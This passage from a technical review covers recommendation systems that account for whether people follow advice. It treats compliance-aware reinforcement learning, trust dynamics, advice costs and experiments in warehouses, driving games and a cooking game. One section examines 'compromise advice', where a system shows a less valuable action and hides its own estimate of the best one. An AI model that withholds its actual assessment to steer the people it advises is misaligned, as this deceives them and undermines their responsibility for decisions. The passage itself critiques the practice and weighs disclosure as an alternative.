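Strengthening privacy eventually made the recommendations much worse. The standard measure, differential privacy, limits how much a change to one person's record can affect the probability of any result. Leaving aside a small additive term, the limit is a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the privacy loss. The comparison with the system that ignores compliance used the least noise tested, which gave a privacy loss between 13 and 16. Even 13 allows a factor of over 400,000, so the formal guarantee is very weak. At an adherence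 of 0.45, more noise reduced the loss from 15.6 to 1.9 and then to 0.45, but the quality of the recommendations dropped sharply beyond the middle setting. These results also relied on 3.2 million synthetic records for each of the five recommendations, all from the same traffic situation and from drivers whose responses never changed.

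## Choosing advice that people will follow

If the adherence probability is the same for every recommendation, the learner can rank recommendations by the value of the actions alone. The drivers in the previous section didn't fit that model, because they responded differently to different suggested accelerations. When people follow some recommendations more readily than others, the learner can do better by recommending a less valuable action that they are more likely to take.

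Suppose the best action is worth 10, but people take it only 30% of the time when the learner recommends it. Another action is worth 8, and people take that one 80% of the time. Anyone who ignores the advice falls back on a habit worth 2. The two recommendations then have expected values of

$$0.3 \times 10 + 0.7 \times 2 = 4.4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.8 \times 8 + 0.2 \times 2 = 6.8$$

so the learner should recommend the action worth 8.

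The comparison depends on how much each action improves on the habit. The best action gains 8 and the compromise gains 6, so the compromise is better advice if people follow it more than 8/6 times as often, here more than 40% of the time. Compromise advice is most useful to people whose own choices are poor, and a better habit can make the best action the better recommendation. If the habit were worth 7, the gains would be 3 and 1, and recommending the best action would add 0.9 on average, against 0.8 for the compromise.

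### The general rule

McLaughlin and Sinchaisri call their framework *compliance-aware reinforcement learning*. It uses the compliance function $\psi(a \mid a^0)$ from the previous section, the probability that a person whose own choice would be $a^0$ accepts a recommendation of $a$. Their rule is to recommend the action that maximises

$$\sum_{a^0} \pi_{\text{base}}(a^0 \mid s)\Big[\psi(a \mid a^0)\,Q^*(s,a) + \bigl(1-\psi(a \mid a^0)\bigr)\,Q^*(s,a^0)\Big]$$

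where $Q^*$ is the action value under the ordinary optimal plan. Subtracting the value of saying nothing, which is the same for every recommendation, leaves

$$\sum_{a^0} \pi_{\text{base}}(a^0 \mid s)\,\psi(a \mid a^0)\,\bigl[Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,a^0)\bigr]$$

Each acceptance counts in proportion to how much it improves on what that person would have done otherwise, so the best recommendation may be one that few people accept.

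In the previous section's example, 60% of physicians would give 8 units, 30% would give 10 and 10% would give 12. Recommending 10 units persuades 60% of those who would give 8 and 20% of those who would give 12. Suppose 10 units is worth 10, 8 units is worth 9, and 12 units is worth 0 because it risks dangerously low blood sugar. Recommending 10 units then raises the average value by $0.6 \times 0.6 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.2 \times 10 = 0.56$. Suppose also that 11 units is worth 8, and that recommending it persuades only physicians who would give 12, but 80% of them. This recommendation raises the average value by $0.1 \times 0.8 \times 8 = 0.64$. It gains more even though only 8% of physicians change their dose, compared with 38% for the other recommendation, because all of that 8% would otherwise have given the dangerous dose.

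If the system asked for the physician's intended dose first, it could recommend 10 units to those planning 8 and 11 units to those planning 12, for a gain of 1.00. (Asking could also backfire, since people may cling to a number once they have stated it.)

The rule's flaw is that it allows for a person ignoring the current recommendation but not later ones, since $Q^*$ is the value of an action when the person follows the optimal plan at every later step. In the five-state example with $\theta = 0.7$, the rule scores recommending State 2 at $0.7 \times 0.55 + 0.3 \times 0.50 = 0.535$ and recommending State 3 at 0.50. The learner therefore recommends State 2, but the actual return is 0.43 because 30% of the people who reach State 2 fall into the trap.

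The mistake enters in the proof, which assumes that later recommendations take compliance into account but then values the future under direct control. The correct version replaces $Q^*$ with values that include later deviations:

$$V_\psi(s) = \max_a \sum_{a^0} \pi_{\text{base}}(a^0 \mid s)\Big[\psi(a \mid a^0)\,Q_\psi(s,a) + \bigl(1-\psi(a \mid a^0)\bigr)\,Q_\psi(s,a^0)\Big]$$

where $Q_\psi(s,a)$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted average of $V_\psi$ over the next states. This is a surrogate MDP again, so value iteration solves it. The printed rule is right for one-off decisions and for the last decision in a sequence.

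McLaughlin and Sinchaisri also assume that people are at least as likely to accept a recommendation when it is closer to optimal, which defeats the purpose of their theorem. If that were true, the best action would have both the largest gain and the highest acceptance, so recommending a compromise could never do better. The rule works without this assumption, which their own example violates because people rarely follow the complex procedure in it but usually follow the simpler one.

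### Tracing the loss to particular decisions

Their *shortfall decomposition* is more reliable. It splits the gap between the optimal return and the return people achieve into a separate cost for each decision. With discounting, it reads

$$V^* - V_{\text{rec}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t^{\text{imp}})\Big)\right]$$

The term in brackets is the value lost by taking the implemented action if every later action is optimal. Because the average is over the states people actually reach under the advice, these losses add up to the true gap. Using $Q^*$ here is harmless because it only measures the losses.

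We can apply this to the route through State 2, again at $\theta = 0.7$. The optimal return is 0.55 and the route earns 0.43, so the gap is 0.12. In State 1, 30% of people go to State 3 and lose 0.05 each, which adds 0.015 to the gap. In State 2, 30% of the people who arrive go on to State 5 and lose 1.0 each, which adds $0.5 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 \times 1.0 = 0.105$. Seven-eighths of the loss therefore occurs in State 2, but the learner should prevent it in State 1 by no longer sending people to State 2.

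To find such places, McLaughlin and Sinchaisri define two measures. The *potential* of a state is the average cost of the baseline action there, and the *efficiency* of the advice is the share of that cost it removes. They call a state a pitfall if its potential is high and the efficiency of the advice there is low. In their case study, this means a potential above 30 minutes and an efficiency below 50%. State 2 would not be a pitfall, because advice that people follow 70% of the time has an efficiency of 70%. A designer should also consider each state's share of the total loss.

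They also bound the loss from advising a person instead of acting directly. Let $\psi_{\min}$ be the lowest acceptance probability for any recommendation, $\Delta$ the largest difference between the best and worst action values in any state, $T$ the number of decisions and $V_{\text{gap}}$ the loss under the baseline alone. The bound is

$$(1-\psi_{\min})\,V_{\text{gap}} + T\,\psi_{\min}\,\Delta\,\bigl(1-\psi_{\min}/2\bigr)$$

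At full adherence this extra term equals $T\Delta/2$, although the true loss is zero because the learner can recommend the optimal action every time. The term comes from a step in the proof that lets an accepted recommendation be as bad as the worst action. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri instead attribute it to the limited set of available actions, but the optimal plan they compare against uses the same set. The term grows until $\psi_{\min} = 1$, although they describe it as largest at intermediate adherence. They acknowledge that the factor $1-\psi_{\min}/2$ is a heuristic.

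The decomposition gives a better bound directly. If the learner always recommends the optimal action, it loses something only when a person rejects the advice. This happens with probability at most $1-\psi_{\min}$ at each step, and each rejection loses at most $\Delta$. The total loss is therefore at most $(1-\psi_{\min})\,T\Delta$, which does vanish at full adherence. The best advice also can't lose more than $V_{\text{gap}}$, since the learner can stay silent. For one type of advice in the case study, $\psi_{\min}$ is 0.79, $T$ is 5, $\Delta$ is 87 minutes and $V_{\text{gap}}$ is 223 minutes. The simpler bound is then 91 minutes, while the printed one is 256 minutes, which is more than the 223 minutes people lose with no advice at all.

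### The same advice in different words

The case study uses the electric-car game from the previous section. In it, 490 people played seven rounds each, for a total of 3,430 trips. In every version the system worked out the best charging decision, and only the wording of the advice differed. *Precise* advice gave a number, such as charging to 45%. *Broad* advice gave a principle, such as charging enough for this segment and the next. An intermediate version added that the player should assume the worst traffic.

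In McLaughlin and Sinchaisri's results, a compliant decision is again one within five minutes of the best.

| | Precise advice | Broad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant decisions while advice was available | 82% | 51% |
| Compliant decisions afterwards, familiar route | 52% | 68% |
| Compliant decisions afterwards, changed conditions | 47% | 61% |
| Median time lost per round while advice was available | 18 min | 67 min |
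| Median time lost afterwards, changed conditions | 142 min | 89 min |

The intermediate version reached 64% while advice was available. On these figures, people benefit more from a number while they are receiving advice, and more from a principle afterward.

The reversal shows that adherence depends on wording, so the designer can choose the wording as well as the action. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri take the reversal as support for their rule that the best advice can differ from the best action, but it can't support that rule because every group received the same best action.

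Several of the case study's numbers also conflict. At one charging stop, the potential is 41 minutes but the best and worst actions differ by only 23, which is impossible because an average loss can't exceed the largest loss. The 53-minute difference in the last row is reported as 37% of total game time, but it is 37% of the 142 minutes lost and less than 5% of a trip, since even the shorter route takes 1,124 minutes with optimal play. The analysis describes rounds 3 to 5 as the advice phase, although 400 of the 490 players received no advice after round 4 and about half of those then switched to a longer route.

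*Precise or Broad?*, by Blaettchen and Sinchaisri, reports the original experiments. Each trip's score is the fraction of the possible improvement over the worst case that the player achieved. In a study with 90 people, players with precise advice scored 0.95 by the last advised round under the harder traffic pattern, compared with 0.65 for broad advice. In another study with 400 people, the scores were 0.98 and 0.92.

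Broad advice helps later in fewer situations than the table suggests. In the smaller study, players who had received precise advice still did better on the same route after the advice stopped, and the difference on a new route was too small to distinguish from chance. In the larger study, players who had received broad advice scored higher when the route stayed the same but the traffic changed, 0.87 to 0.72. On a longer, unfamiliar route, all groups scored 0.86. These results match Blaettchen and Sinchaisri's prediction that a memorised number still works if little changes, a principle helps when the number no longer fits, and neither helps much if the task is too different.

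### Larger boxes in Alibaba's warehouses

A test of the rule has to change the recommended action itself. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports such a test in the Alibaba warehouses from the first section. Packing workers there departed from the software's instructions for 5.8% of packages, either because they knew better or because the instruction was hard to carry out.

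The new algorithm uses machine learning to predict which packages workers are likely to move to a larger box, and changes its instructions for those packages. The researchers randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the original one. Among the packages that the new algorithm targeted, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

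The drop in switching is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because a system can always reduce disagreement by recommending what people were going to do anyway. The saving in packing time is better evidence, because the company wanted faster packing. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, reports that the algorithm could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year. A full accounting would subtract the cost of any extra cardboard and shipping space.

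The predicted chances of overruling may have been too high. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe the targeted orders as those with more than a 50% chance that the worker would overrule the software, but under the original algorithm workers switched to a larger box for only 29.5% of them. Unless the rest of the overruling took some other form, the revised algorithm changed many instructions that workers would have followed. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet call the method an ad hoc adjustment and prefer to include adherence in the optimisation itself. The algorithm would then compare expected values instead of using a cut-off, and would change an instruction only when the change had the higher expected value.

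The experiment randomised orders rather than workers, so the same person could pack boxes under both algorithms. The experiment therefore measures workers' immediate response to a changed instruction, and can't show whether they come to trust one system more than the other.

### Tips for a virtual kitchen

In an experiment with a cooking game, by contrast, the advice people followed less helped them more. *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2025) had people manage a virtual kitchen that makes four burgers. Players assign chopping, cooking and plating to a chef, a sous-chef and a server, who work at different speeds. In the harder version, the chef leaves after two rounds and players have to adapt over the next four.

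The algorithm looks for the one short tip that would help players most. It first learns a near-optimal policy and its action values. Then, for each candidate tip, it uses the logged decisions of earlier players to add up how much the action values would have risen if those players had followed the tip wherever it applied. This calculation assumes that people follow the tip, since Bastani and colleagues found it hard to predict whether people would adopt a tip without first trying it out.

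They compared this tip with two others and with no tip at all. Earlier players chose one of the alternatives by vote, and a simpler algorithm chose the other by looking for frequent differences between people's actions and the optimal policy's. Nobody learned where their tip came from. The easier version had 1,317 participants and the harder one had 1,011.

In the harder version, the learned tip was for the server to cook twice. With the chef gone, this is part of the only way to finish in the minimum of 34 steps, though it looks wrong because the server takes 12 steps to cook a burger and the sous-chef takes 8. The players' tip was for the server to cook once. More people acted on the players' tip, but those who saw the learned tip finished faster, averaging 37.1 steps in the last round. Among them, 19% played perfectly, compared with less than 1% of every other group.

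This doesn't contradict the rule, because people without any tip also tended to have the server cook once. The players' tip had a high match rate but changed little, like a recommendation of 8 units to a physician who always gives 8. A designer who used the match rate in place of $\psi$ would have chosen the players' tip.

The simpler algorithm's tip was that the sous-chef should plate twice. This is also part of optimal play, yet people who saw the tip did worse than people who saw no tip. Bastani and colleagues suggest that players couldn't fit it into the rest of their plan. This real experiment shows the same problem as State 2, where one step of a good plan harms people who don't know the other steps.

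A follow-up with 1,496 people tested whether pushing people to follow the learned tip helps. Paying players to follow it raised compliance in the last round by 18 percentage points, even though the payments had stopped two rounds earlier. Telling them that successful players followed it raised compliance by 8 points, and doing both raised it by 13. Payment alone improved performance by 0.4 steps, while the other two groups did not measurably improve. Bastani and colleagues conclude that higher compliance may not improve performance, but the result for payment is about what one should expect. The algorithm had estimated that the tip would save roughly two steps, so an 18-point rise in compliance should save about 0.4 steps on average. The other two groups improved less than the same calculation predicts.

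### When trust changes with experience

Compliance with the learned tip more than doubled over the four rounds without the chef, as players discovered that it worked. A designer who chose the final advice based on compliance in the first of those rounds would have undervalued the tip. The model therefore needs a variable for the person's current willingness to follow advice, which can rise or fall depending on what happens.

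Call this variable trust, $z$. The state of the problem becomes the pair $(s,z)$, and the adherence probability $\theta(a,z)$ depends on the recommendation and on trust. The planning equation keeps its form:

$$V(s,z) = \max_a\Big\{\theta(a,z)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[r + \gamma V(s',z') \mid \text{follows } a\bigr] + \bigl(1-\theta(a,z)\bigr)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[r + \gamma V(s',z') \mid \text{habit}\bigr]\Big\}$$

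Besides influencing the person's action, the recommendation can now change $z'$, the trust the person brings to the next decision. The learner may therefore accept a smaller immediate gain to keep the person listening to later advice.

Suppose a bold recommendation improves on the habit by 8 and people follow it half the time, while a modest one improves on it by 6 and people follow it 60% of the time. For today's decision alone, the bold advice is better, with an expected gain of 4.0 against 3.6. Following the advice for tomorrow's decision gains 10. People normally follow that advice 60% of the time, but only 20% if they followed today's recommendation and saw it go wrong. When people follow it, bold advice visibly goes wrong 40% of the time, and modest advice 10%.

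| Advice today | Gain today | Chance of a visible failure | Gain tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 4.0 | 20% | 5.20 | 9.20 |
| Modest | 3.6 | 6% | 5.76 | 9.36 |

The modest advice gives better results when the plan covers tomorrow as well as today. The averages for the bold advice already include its failures, so its disadvantage comes entirely from how people react to seeing it fail. Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting experiments, described in the first section, suggest that this reaction can be strong.

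In practice the learner can't observe trust and has to infer it from what people do, as with the unmotivated machine operator in the previous section. Suppose a trusting person follows a certain recommendation 80% of the time and a distrustful one 20% of the time, and the learner starts with even odds. After one refusal, the probability that the person is trusting falls to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.8} = 0.2$$

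and the predicted chance that they follow the next such recommendation falls from 50% to 32%. The learner then adjusts this probability for whatever the outcome did to trust. Planning over beliefs of this kind is called a *partially observable MDP*. It is much harder to solve exactly than an ordinary MDP, because the belief can take any value between 0 and 1.

Some recommendations reveal more than others about whether a person trusts the learner. If trusting and distrustful people both follow an easy recommendation 95% of the time, seeing someone follow it doesn't change the odds that they are trusting. A learner that makes only easy recommendations therefore never finds out whether the person would follow a bolder one.

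### Why experience may never settle the question

People may not come to rely more on a good system as evidence builds up. De Véricourt and Gurkan, in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, show that even a rational person may never learn whether the machine is better. Their decision-maker, introduced in the section on planning, updates her belief about the machine by Bayes' rule, but she gets evidence only when she acts, for example by ordering a biopsy.

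A simplified case shows how this can block learning. Suppose a physician is unsure whether a machine is good or mediocre. Both kinds perform equally well on patients she would biopsy anyway, but they differ on patients she would send home. When a good machine recommends a biopsy for one of these patients, the chance of a tumour is 50%, compared with 5% for a mediocre machine. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that the machine is good, she puts the chance of a tumour at $0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.14$. If she considers a biopsy worthwhile only when the chance of a tumour is above 20%, she declines. She then gets no biopsy result, so her belief about the machine doesn't change. She will decline the next such recommendation for the same reason, and will never learn whether the machine is good.

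*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* describes a doctor who could find out how good a machine's advice is by ordering a few biopsies. She won't order biopsies she considers unjustified just to test the machine, because the stakes are high and she concentrates on the best choice for the patient in front of her.

De Véricourt and Gurkan use a richer model, in which the decision-maker's belief can keep changing. According to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's summary of the result, in some situations the decision-maker continues to overrule the machine with some probability forever. ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where both De Véricourt and Gurkan work, concludes that people who keep overriding a good algorithm aren't necessarily averse to algorithms. The way their work is set up can hide the evidence that the algorithm is good.

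A low adherence rate is weak evidence about the quality of a learning system's advice, even after years of use. Compromise advice can permanently keep the physician from finding out when the system's recommendations are better than her own decisions, because a system that recommends a biopsy only when she already wants one never disagrees with her. A hospital can supply the missing evidence, for example by following up the patients she sent home and reporting which of them later turned out to have a tumour.

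### Does compromise advice mislead people?

A physician who reads a recommendation of 8 units will normally assume that 8 units is the best dose the system could find. If the system found that 10 was better but showed 8 because she was more likely to accept it, she will have a false belief about her patient. She is also still responsible for the decision, but can't weigh the case for 10 units because she never sees it.

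The practice can also stop working once physicians know about it. Suppose they learn that the system moves its recommendations halfway towards their usual dose. A physician who usually gives 8 units and sees a recommendation of 10 can work out that the system calculated 12 as the best dose. If she is right and gives 12, the adjustment has achieved nothing. If she applies the same correction to a system that doesn't adjust its recommendations, she overdoses the patient. And if the learner adapts to her correction by adjusting further, the recommendation gradually stops indicating which dose the system calculated as best.

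The strength of this objection depends on why people reject the better action. If a ward often misses next-day monitoring, a safer drug is the better choice for that ward, and a physician who knew the reasoning would probably agree. The same is true of giving a warehouse worker a box that is easier to pack. The objection is strongest when the person could carry out the better action and rejects it only because they think it is wrong. In that case, the person's judgment conflicts with the system's estimate on a question of fact, and the system resolves the conflict without disclosing its estimate.

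There is little direct evidence on whether compromise advice reduces trust later. Bastani and colleagues warn that poor tips can make people lose trust in machine learning, and partly for this reason they removed candidate tips that often contradicted the optimal policy. Their experiment didn't measure trust, but its results suggest a different harm. People who saw the incorrect but intuitive tip followed it more as the rounds went on, and almost none of them found the optimal strategy. The tip kept them from learning something better, and they had no reason to suspect it.

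One answer to the objection is to disclose both options, with a note that 10 units is better on the evidence but that 8 is a reasonable alternative. Disclosure needn't lower the expected value much. In the example at the start of this section, suppose that 20% of people who see both options with their values choose the best action, 55% choose the compromise and 25% stay with their habit. The expected value is $0.2 \times 10 + 0.55 \times 8 + 0.25 \times 2 = 6.9$, slightly more than the 6.8 from recommending the compromise alone. Real responses could be better or worse than these invented ones, so a designer has to measure them.

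When several actions are almost equally good, the system can offer all of them without misleading anyone. The shortfall decomposition implies that if every option on the list is within $\varepsilon$ of the best one and people always choose from the list, the total loss over $T$ decisions is at most $T\varepsilon$. In the charging game, a tolerance of five minutes at each of five stops adds at most 25 minutes to a 1,124-minute trip. Having a choice also gives people some control over the output, which made them more willing to use an algorithm in Dietvorst and colleagues' later experiments. But a list of near-equals doesn't help when the action people would accept is clearly worse than the best one, which is when the temptation to compromise is greatest.

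The remaining option is to keep recommending the best action and explain it better. In the larger charging study, half of the players saw a short reason with each piece of advice, such as that each stop adds a fixed half-hour, so making fewer stops saves time. Blaettchen and Sinchaisri estimate adherence with a model that separates following the advice from habit. By this estimate, reasons raised adherence by similar amounts for broad and precise advice, bringing broad advice up to the level of precise advice without reasons. Reasons also helped people keep what they had learned. After the advice stopped, players on the familiar route who had received precise advice scored 0.87 with reasons and 0.75 without.

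Explanations did not have this effect on the sepsis clinicians in the first section. A player can check the correct answer in the charging game with a little arithmetic, but a clinician can't verify a claim about vasopressors that way and may have good reason to doubt it. When an explanation can't settle the disagreement, disclosure at least lets the physician see both doses. Her choice between them then gives the system information it would not get if it adjusted the recommendation without telling her.

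## Deciding when to advise and when to stay silent

Every recommendation takes some attention. A physician who sees two doses on the screen has to read them, and a driver who hears advice at every junction may switch the system off. Chen and colleagues account for this by letting the system withhold advice and giving it a fixed penalty $\beta$ for each recommendation.

### When is a recommendation worth the interruption?

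For a single decision, the learner should advise when

$$\theta \times \text{gain} > \beta$$

where the gain is how much the recommended action improves on what the person would do without advice. With $\beta = 0.3$, the test works out as follows for four invented cases.

| User | Gain | $\theta$ | $\theta \times$ gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice who listens | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | Advise |
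| Novice who rarely listens | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | Stay silent |
| Expert who listens | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | Stay silent |
| Novice who rarely listens, in an emergency | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.80 | Advise |

The learner gives little advice to experts, who have little to gain from it, or to people who rarely act on it. It still advises both groups when the stakes are high enough.

Without the cost $\beta$, the option to stay silent would make no difference in the mixture model. The best action is at least as good as the baseline on average, so recommending it can't do harm.

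This test uses the mixture model's $\theta$, so Chen and colleagues' match rate must be converted first. If people take an action 80% of the time when advised and 60% of the time when not, $\theta$ is 0.5. With a gain of 0.5, the advice is worth 0.25, and the learner should stay silent. Using the 80% match rate as $\theta$ would give 0.40, and the learner would wrongly advise.

A penalty for giving advice also makes the learner more likely to get stuck on an early underestimate of adherence, which is another reason to plan optimistically, as UCB-ADherence does. In the first row of the table, an adherence estimate of 0.5 instead of 0.8 would be enough to stop the learner from advising.

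*The Value of AI Advice* (2024) applies a similar test to separate decisions, such as individual diagnoses. The expert decides first. The system then uses the expert's confidence and its own to estimate how likely the expert is to accept a different answer, and it advises only if doing so would lower the expected loss. Knowing the first decision makes the benefit of advising much easier to estimate, but the expert has to commit to an answer every time.

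### Counting the cost of later advice

In a sequence of decisions, the gain depends on what happens later, including how much more advice the person will need. Let $Q_\beta(s,a)$ be the value of the person taking action $a$ in state $s$, allowing for later deviations and subtracting the cost of later advice. The learner advises $a$ when

$$\theta\left[Q_\beta(s,a) - \sum_{a'} \pi_{\text{base}}(a' \mid s)\, Q_\beta(s,a')\right] > \beta$$

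In the five-state example with full adherence and $\gamma = 0.5$, the route through State 2 yields 0.55 and the baseline yields 0.50. The route requires a recommendation in State 1 and another in State 2, each with a penalty of $\beta$. Discounting halves the second penalty, so the total is $1.5\beta$, and the route is worth recommending only if $\beta$ is below about 0.033. But if someone is already in State 2, the learner should advise them whenever $\beta$ is below 1, because the advice keeps them out of the trap.

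Chen and colleagues prove that wherever their learner advises, advising now and giving the best advice ever after would return at least $\beta$ more than never advising again, if recommendations were free. This guarantee is weak because it would allow a useless recommendation today if tomorrow's were worth 0.5. The planning equation implies a stronger condition, that each recommendation must justify its own cost. Before that cost is subtracted, advising now must return at least $\beta$ more than staying silent *now* and continuing optimally.

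They also suggest ranking states by how critical advice is, by solving the problem for different values of $\beta$. This usually makes sense, but the ranking can be inconsistent, because raising the cost of advice can make the learner give advice in a state where it previously gave none. Suppose a driver needs advice at two junctions on their usual road. A quieter road has no such junctions, but its extra travel time costs 0.1, and sending the driver there takes one recommendation. At $\beta = 0.05$, the usual road costs 0.10 and the quiet road costs 0.15, so the learner gives no advice at the start. At $\beta = 0.2$, the costs are 0.40 and 0.30, so it recommends the quiet road.

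### A budget instead of a price

Few people could say how many stars in a game, or how many minutes of driving, an interruption costs them. It is easier to say "no more than three times per trip". Chen and colleagues' second version maximises the return subject to a budget of at most $D$ recommendations per episode:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\text{number of recommendations}\big] \le D$$

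where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode.

For every budget, there is a penalty $\beta$ per recommendation at which the best policy under the budget is also optimal for the penalised version. This $\beta$ is the rate at which the best average return increases as the budget grows. If $\beta$ is 0.3, allowing one extra recommendation every ten episodes raises the average return by about 0.03 per episode.

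But the budget holds only on average, while someone who asks for "no more than three" wants a strict limit. In the five-state example with full adherence and $D = 1$, the route through State 2 needs two recommendations, and giving only the first sends people into the trap. The best policy under the average budget is to toss a coin at the start and give either both recommendations or neither, which earns 0.525. Under a strict limit of one, the best policy is to stay silent, which earns 0.50.

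A designer can enforce a strict limit of $D$ recommendations by adding the number remaining to the state. Each recommendation lowers the number by one, and at zero the learner can only stay silent. Value iteration works as before, with $D+1$ times as many states.

Interruptions also differ in cost. *Timing is Everything* (2022) studies the same problem for costly actions in general, and one of its examples is a cost with a fixed part and a part that depends on the action. For advice, this could give a spoken instruction a higher cost than a dashboard light.

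### Explore once, then choose the price

The cost of advice, $\beta$, changes the rewards but not how the person responds or what happens next. A learner that starts out knowing neither the environment nor the person can therefore learn one good model of the transitions and use it for every cost and every budget, without retraining for each $\beta$. Chen and colleagues do this with RFE-β, a two-stage algorithm that uses *reward-free exploration*, a method from Jin and colleagues (2020).

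1. For each step $h$, state $s$ and recommendation $a$, the learner keeps an uncertainty score $W_h(s,a)$, which starts at its maximum, $H$.
2. In each episode, it makes the recommendation with the highest score in every state it reaches.
3. It records what happened and updates its estimates of the transitions and rewards, along with the scores:

$$W_h(s,a) = \min\left\{H,\;\; \frac{16H^2\,\phi}{n_h(s,a)} + \left(1+\frac1H\right)\sum_{s'}\hat p_h(s' \mid s,a)\max_{a'}W_{h+1}(s',a')\right\}$$

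4. It stops exploring once the score at the start of the episode is low enough to guarantee the accuracy the designer asked for.
5. It then computes the best advice for any $\beta$ or $D$ from the estimated model, with no further interaction.

The first term in the score is the uncertainty about this recommendation, which falls as the number of trials $n_h(s,a)$ grows ($\phi$ grows only logarithmically with that number). The second is the uncertainty about the states it leads to. The learner therefore explores parts of the problem it knows little about, even if they are several steps away. The printed algorithm takes the highest score over recommendations only. It must also include silence, or the learner would never observe the baseline it later compares its advice with.

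With high probability, every resulting policy is within $\epsilon$ of the best one for its $\beta$ after a number of episodes of order

$$\frac{H^5SA}{\epsilon^2}$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. This is the headline bound. The full theorem multiplies it by a logarithm *plus* $S$, so with many states the order is really $H^5S^2A/\epsilon^2$, which is also what the appendix gives. Two of the factors of $H$ are the price of covering every cost up to $H$, since the learner then needs $H$ times the precision.

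Chen and colleagues cite an algorithm by Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2021) that needs on the order of $H^2S^3A/\epsilon^2$ episodes for a single budget fixed in advance. On a grid with 140 cells and about 20 steps, that bound is nearly 60 times smaller than the one for exploring without a reward. However, the data from exploring without a reward can be reused.

These bounds are little help in predicting how long training takes in practice. On the same grid, with $\epsilon = \delta = 0.1$ ($\delta$ is the accepted probability of failure), the learner would have to try one recommendation in one cell more than 700,000 times before its uncertainty score dropped below the starting value. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues shrank the uncertainty term to a tenth and left out the stopping test.

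A more serious problem is that real users would probably stop following the recommendations during exploration. While exploring, the learner ignores $\beta$ and recommends whatever it is most uncertain about, however bad it may be. It would repeatedly tell someone playing a game to fly into walls, even though the system is meant to interrupt them less. Once the player stopped following it, the adherence rates it had measured would be wrong. The method is better suited to a simulator built from existing records.

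### A greedy player and a cautious one

Chen and colleagues tested the method on the 7-by-20 Flappy Bird grid, again with a greedy player who chases stars and a cautious one who avoids walls. The first part of the map has mostly stars, the second has mostly walls, and the third has a mixture.

With $\beta = 0.3$, each interruption carries a penalty of three-tenths of a star. The greedy player does well alone in the first part, and the learner advised them almost only in the second and third. It advised the cautious player mainly in the first and third parts and stayed silent through most of the walls.

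With this penalty per recommendation and 90% adherence, the learner should make two recommendations, but not three, to reach an extra star. If it gives up as soon as the player ignores one, two recommendations incur an average total penalty of 0.57 and succeed 81% of the time, while three incur 0.81 and succeed 73% of the time.

The penalty for giving advice may not explain all of the silences, though. The players follow most advice with probability 0.9, even when it matches a move they would have made anyway. Taken literally, this means that advising a player to make the right move can reduce the chance that they make it from 100% to 90%. Silence would then be better in those cells even without the penalty.

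They tested the budgeted version on a smaller map, where the best plan for the greedy player takes two recommendations. After 1,500 episodes of training with a budget of one, the reward-free method did slightly better than Kalagarla and colleagues' algorithm. It then produced near-optimal advice for budgets of two to five from the same data, which the other algorithm couldn't do because it hadn't explored enough of the map. This is the clearest evidence for exploring first and choosing the budget later. In a driving game with 19,683 states, the method also came close to the best possible return for ten different penalties for giving advice, ranging from 0.1 to 1.

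### Learning when to depart from a default policy

Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy-MDPs*, study a program that acts for itself but can also leave the decision to a default policy. Taking control costs a penalty $\eta$. The program takes control when the *lazy-gap*,

$$G(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \sum_{a'} \pi_{\text{default}}(a' \mid s)\,Q(s,a')$$

is larger than $\eta$. This is the test for giving advice with $\theta = 1$, because the environment always carries out the action the program chooses.

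They also show how to find the range of useful penalties. If $\eta$ is at least as large as the biggest lazy-gap under the default policy, the program never takes control. The same argument works for advice if the designer multiplies that gap by $\theta$. In the five-state example, the biggest gap is 1, in State 2, so at $\theta = 0.7$ the learner never gives advice if $\beta$ is above 0.7. A designer can calculate this limit from the baseline alone, before working out any advice.

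One of Jacq and colleagues' test problems is a grid with three rivers. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and falling into the water brings a penalty of 100. The default policy is perfect on land but moves at random on the bridges, and the program learns to take control only on the bridges. The researchers argue that such policies are easy to interpret because they show where decisions matter.

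When a human sometimes ignores advice, the places where advice matters most can change. Suppose each bridge takes one step to cross, people follow advice 90% of the time and otherwise move randomly, and half of those random moves end in the water. The chance of falling in somewhere along the way is then about 14%, which is too high for a reward of 1. The learner should advise people to stay off the bridges, so advice now matters most on the bank, before they start to cross.

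Jacq and colleagues tested the program on Atari games with a default policy that moves at random. In Gravitar, the program scored nearly as high as a standard network while taking control less than 10% of the time. In Frostbite, it doubled the standard network's score at low penalties, apparently because leaving some moves to chance helped it explore. These results, averaged over three runs, show that a few decisions can account for most of the score. The percentages don't carry over to advice, though, because a physician's habits are much better than random moves.

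### Switching control between human and machine

A semi-autonomous car can take the wheel instead of making suggestions. In *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* (Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues, 2020), an algorithm decides at each step whether the human or the machine drives. It minimises the sum of a penalty for what happens on the road, a penalty that depends on who is driving, and a penalty for each switch.

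In their experiments, the penalty for control applies when the *human* drives, since driving is work. This is the reverse of $\beta$, which penalizes the machine for getting involved. Chen and colleagues' model also has no switching cost, so five recommendations in a row incur a total penalty of $5\beta$. If people are mainly annoyed by the initial interruption, a designer could penalize the first recommendation more than each of the next four. The learner would then need to track whether it was already advising.

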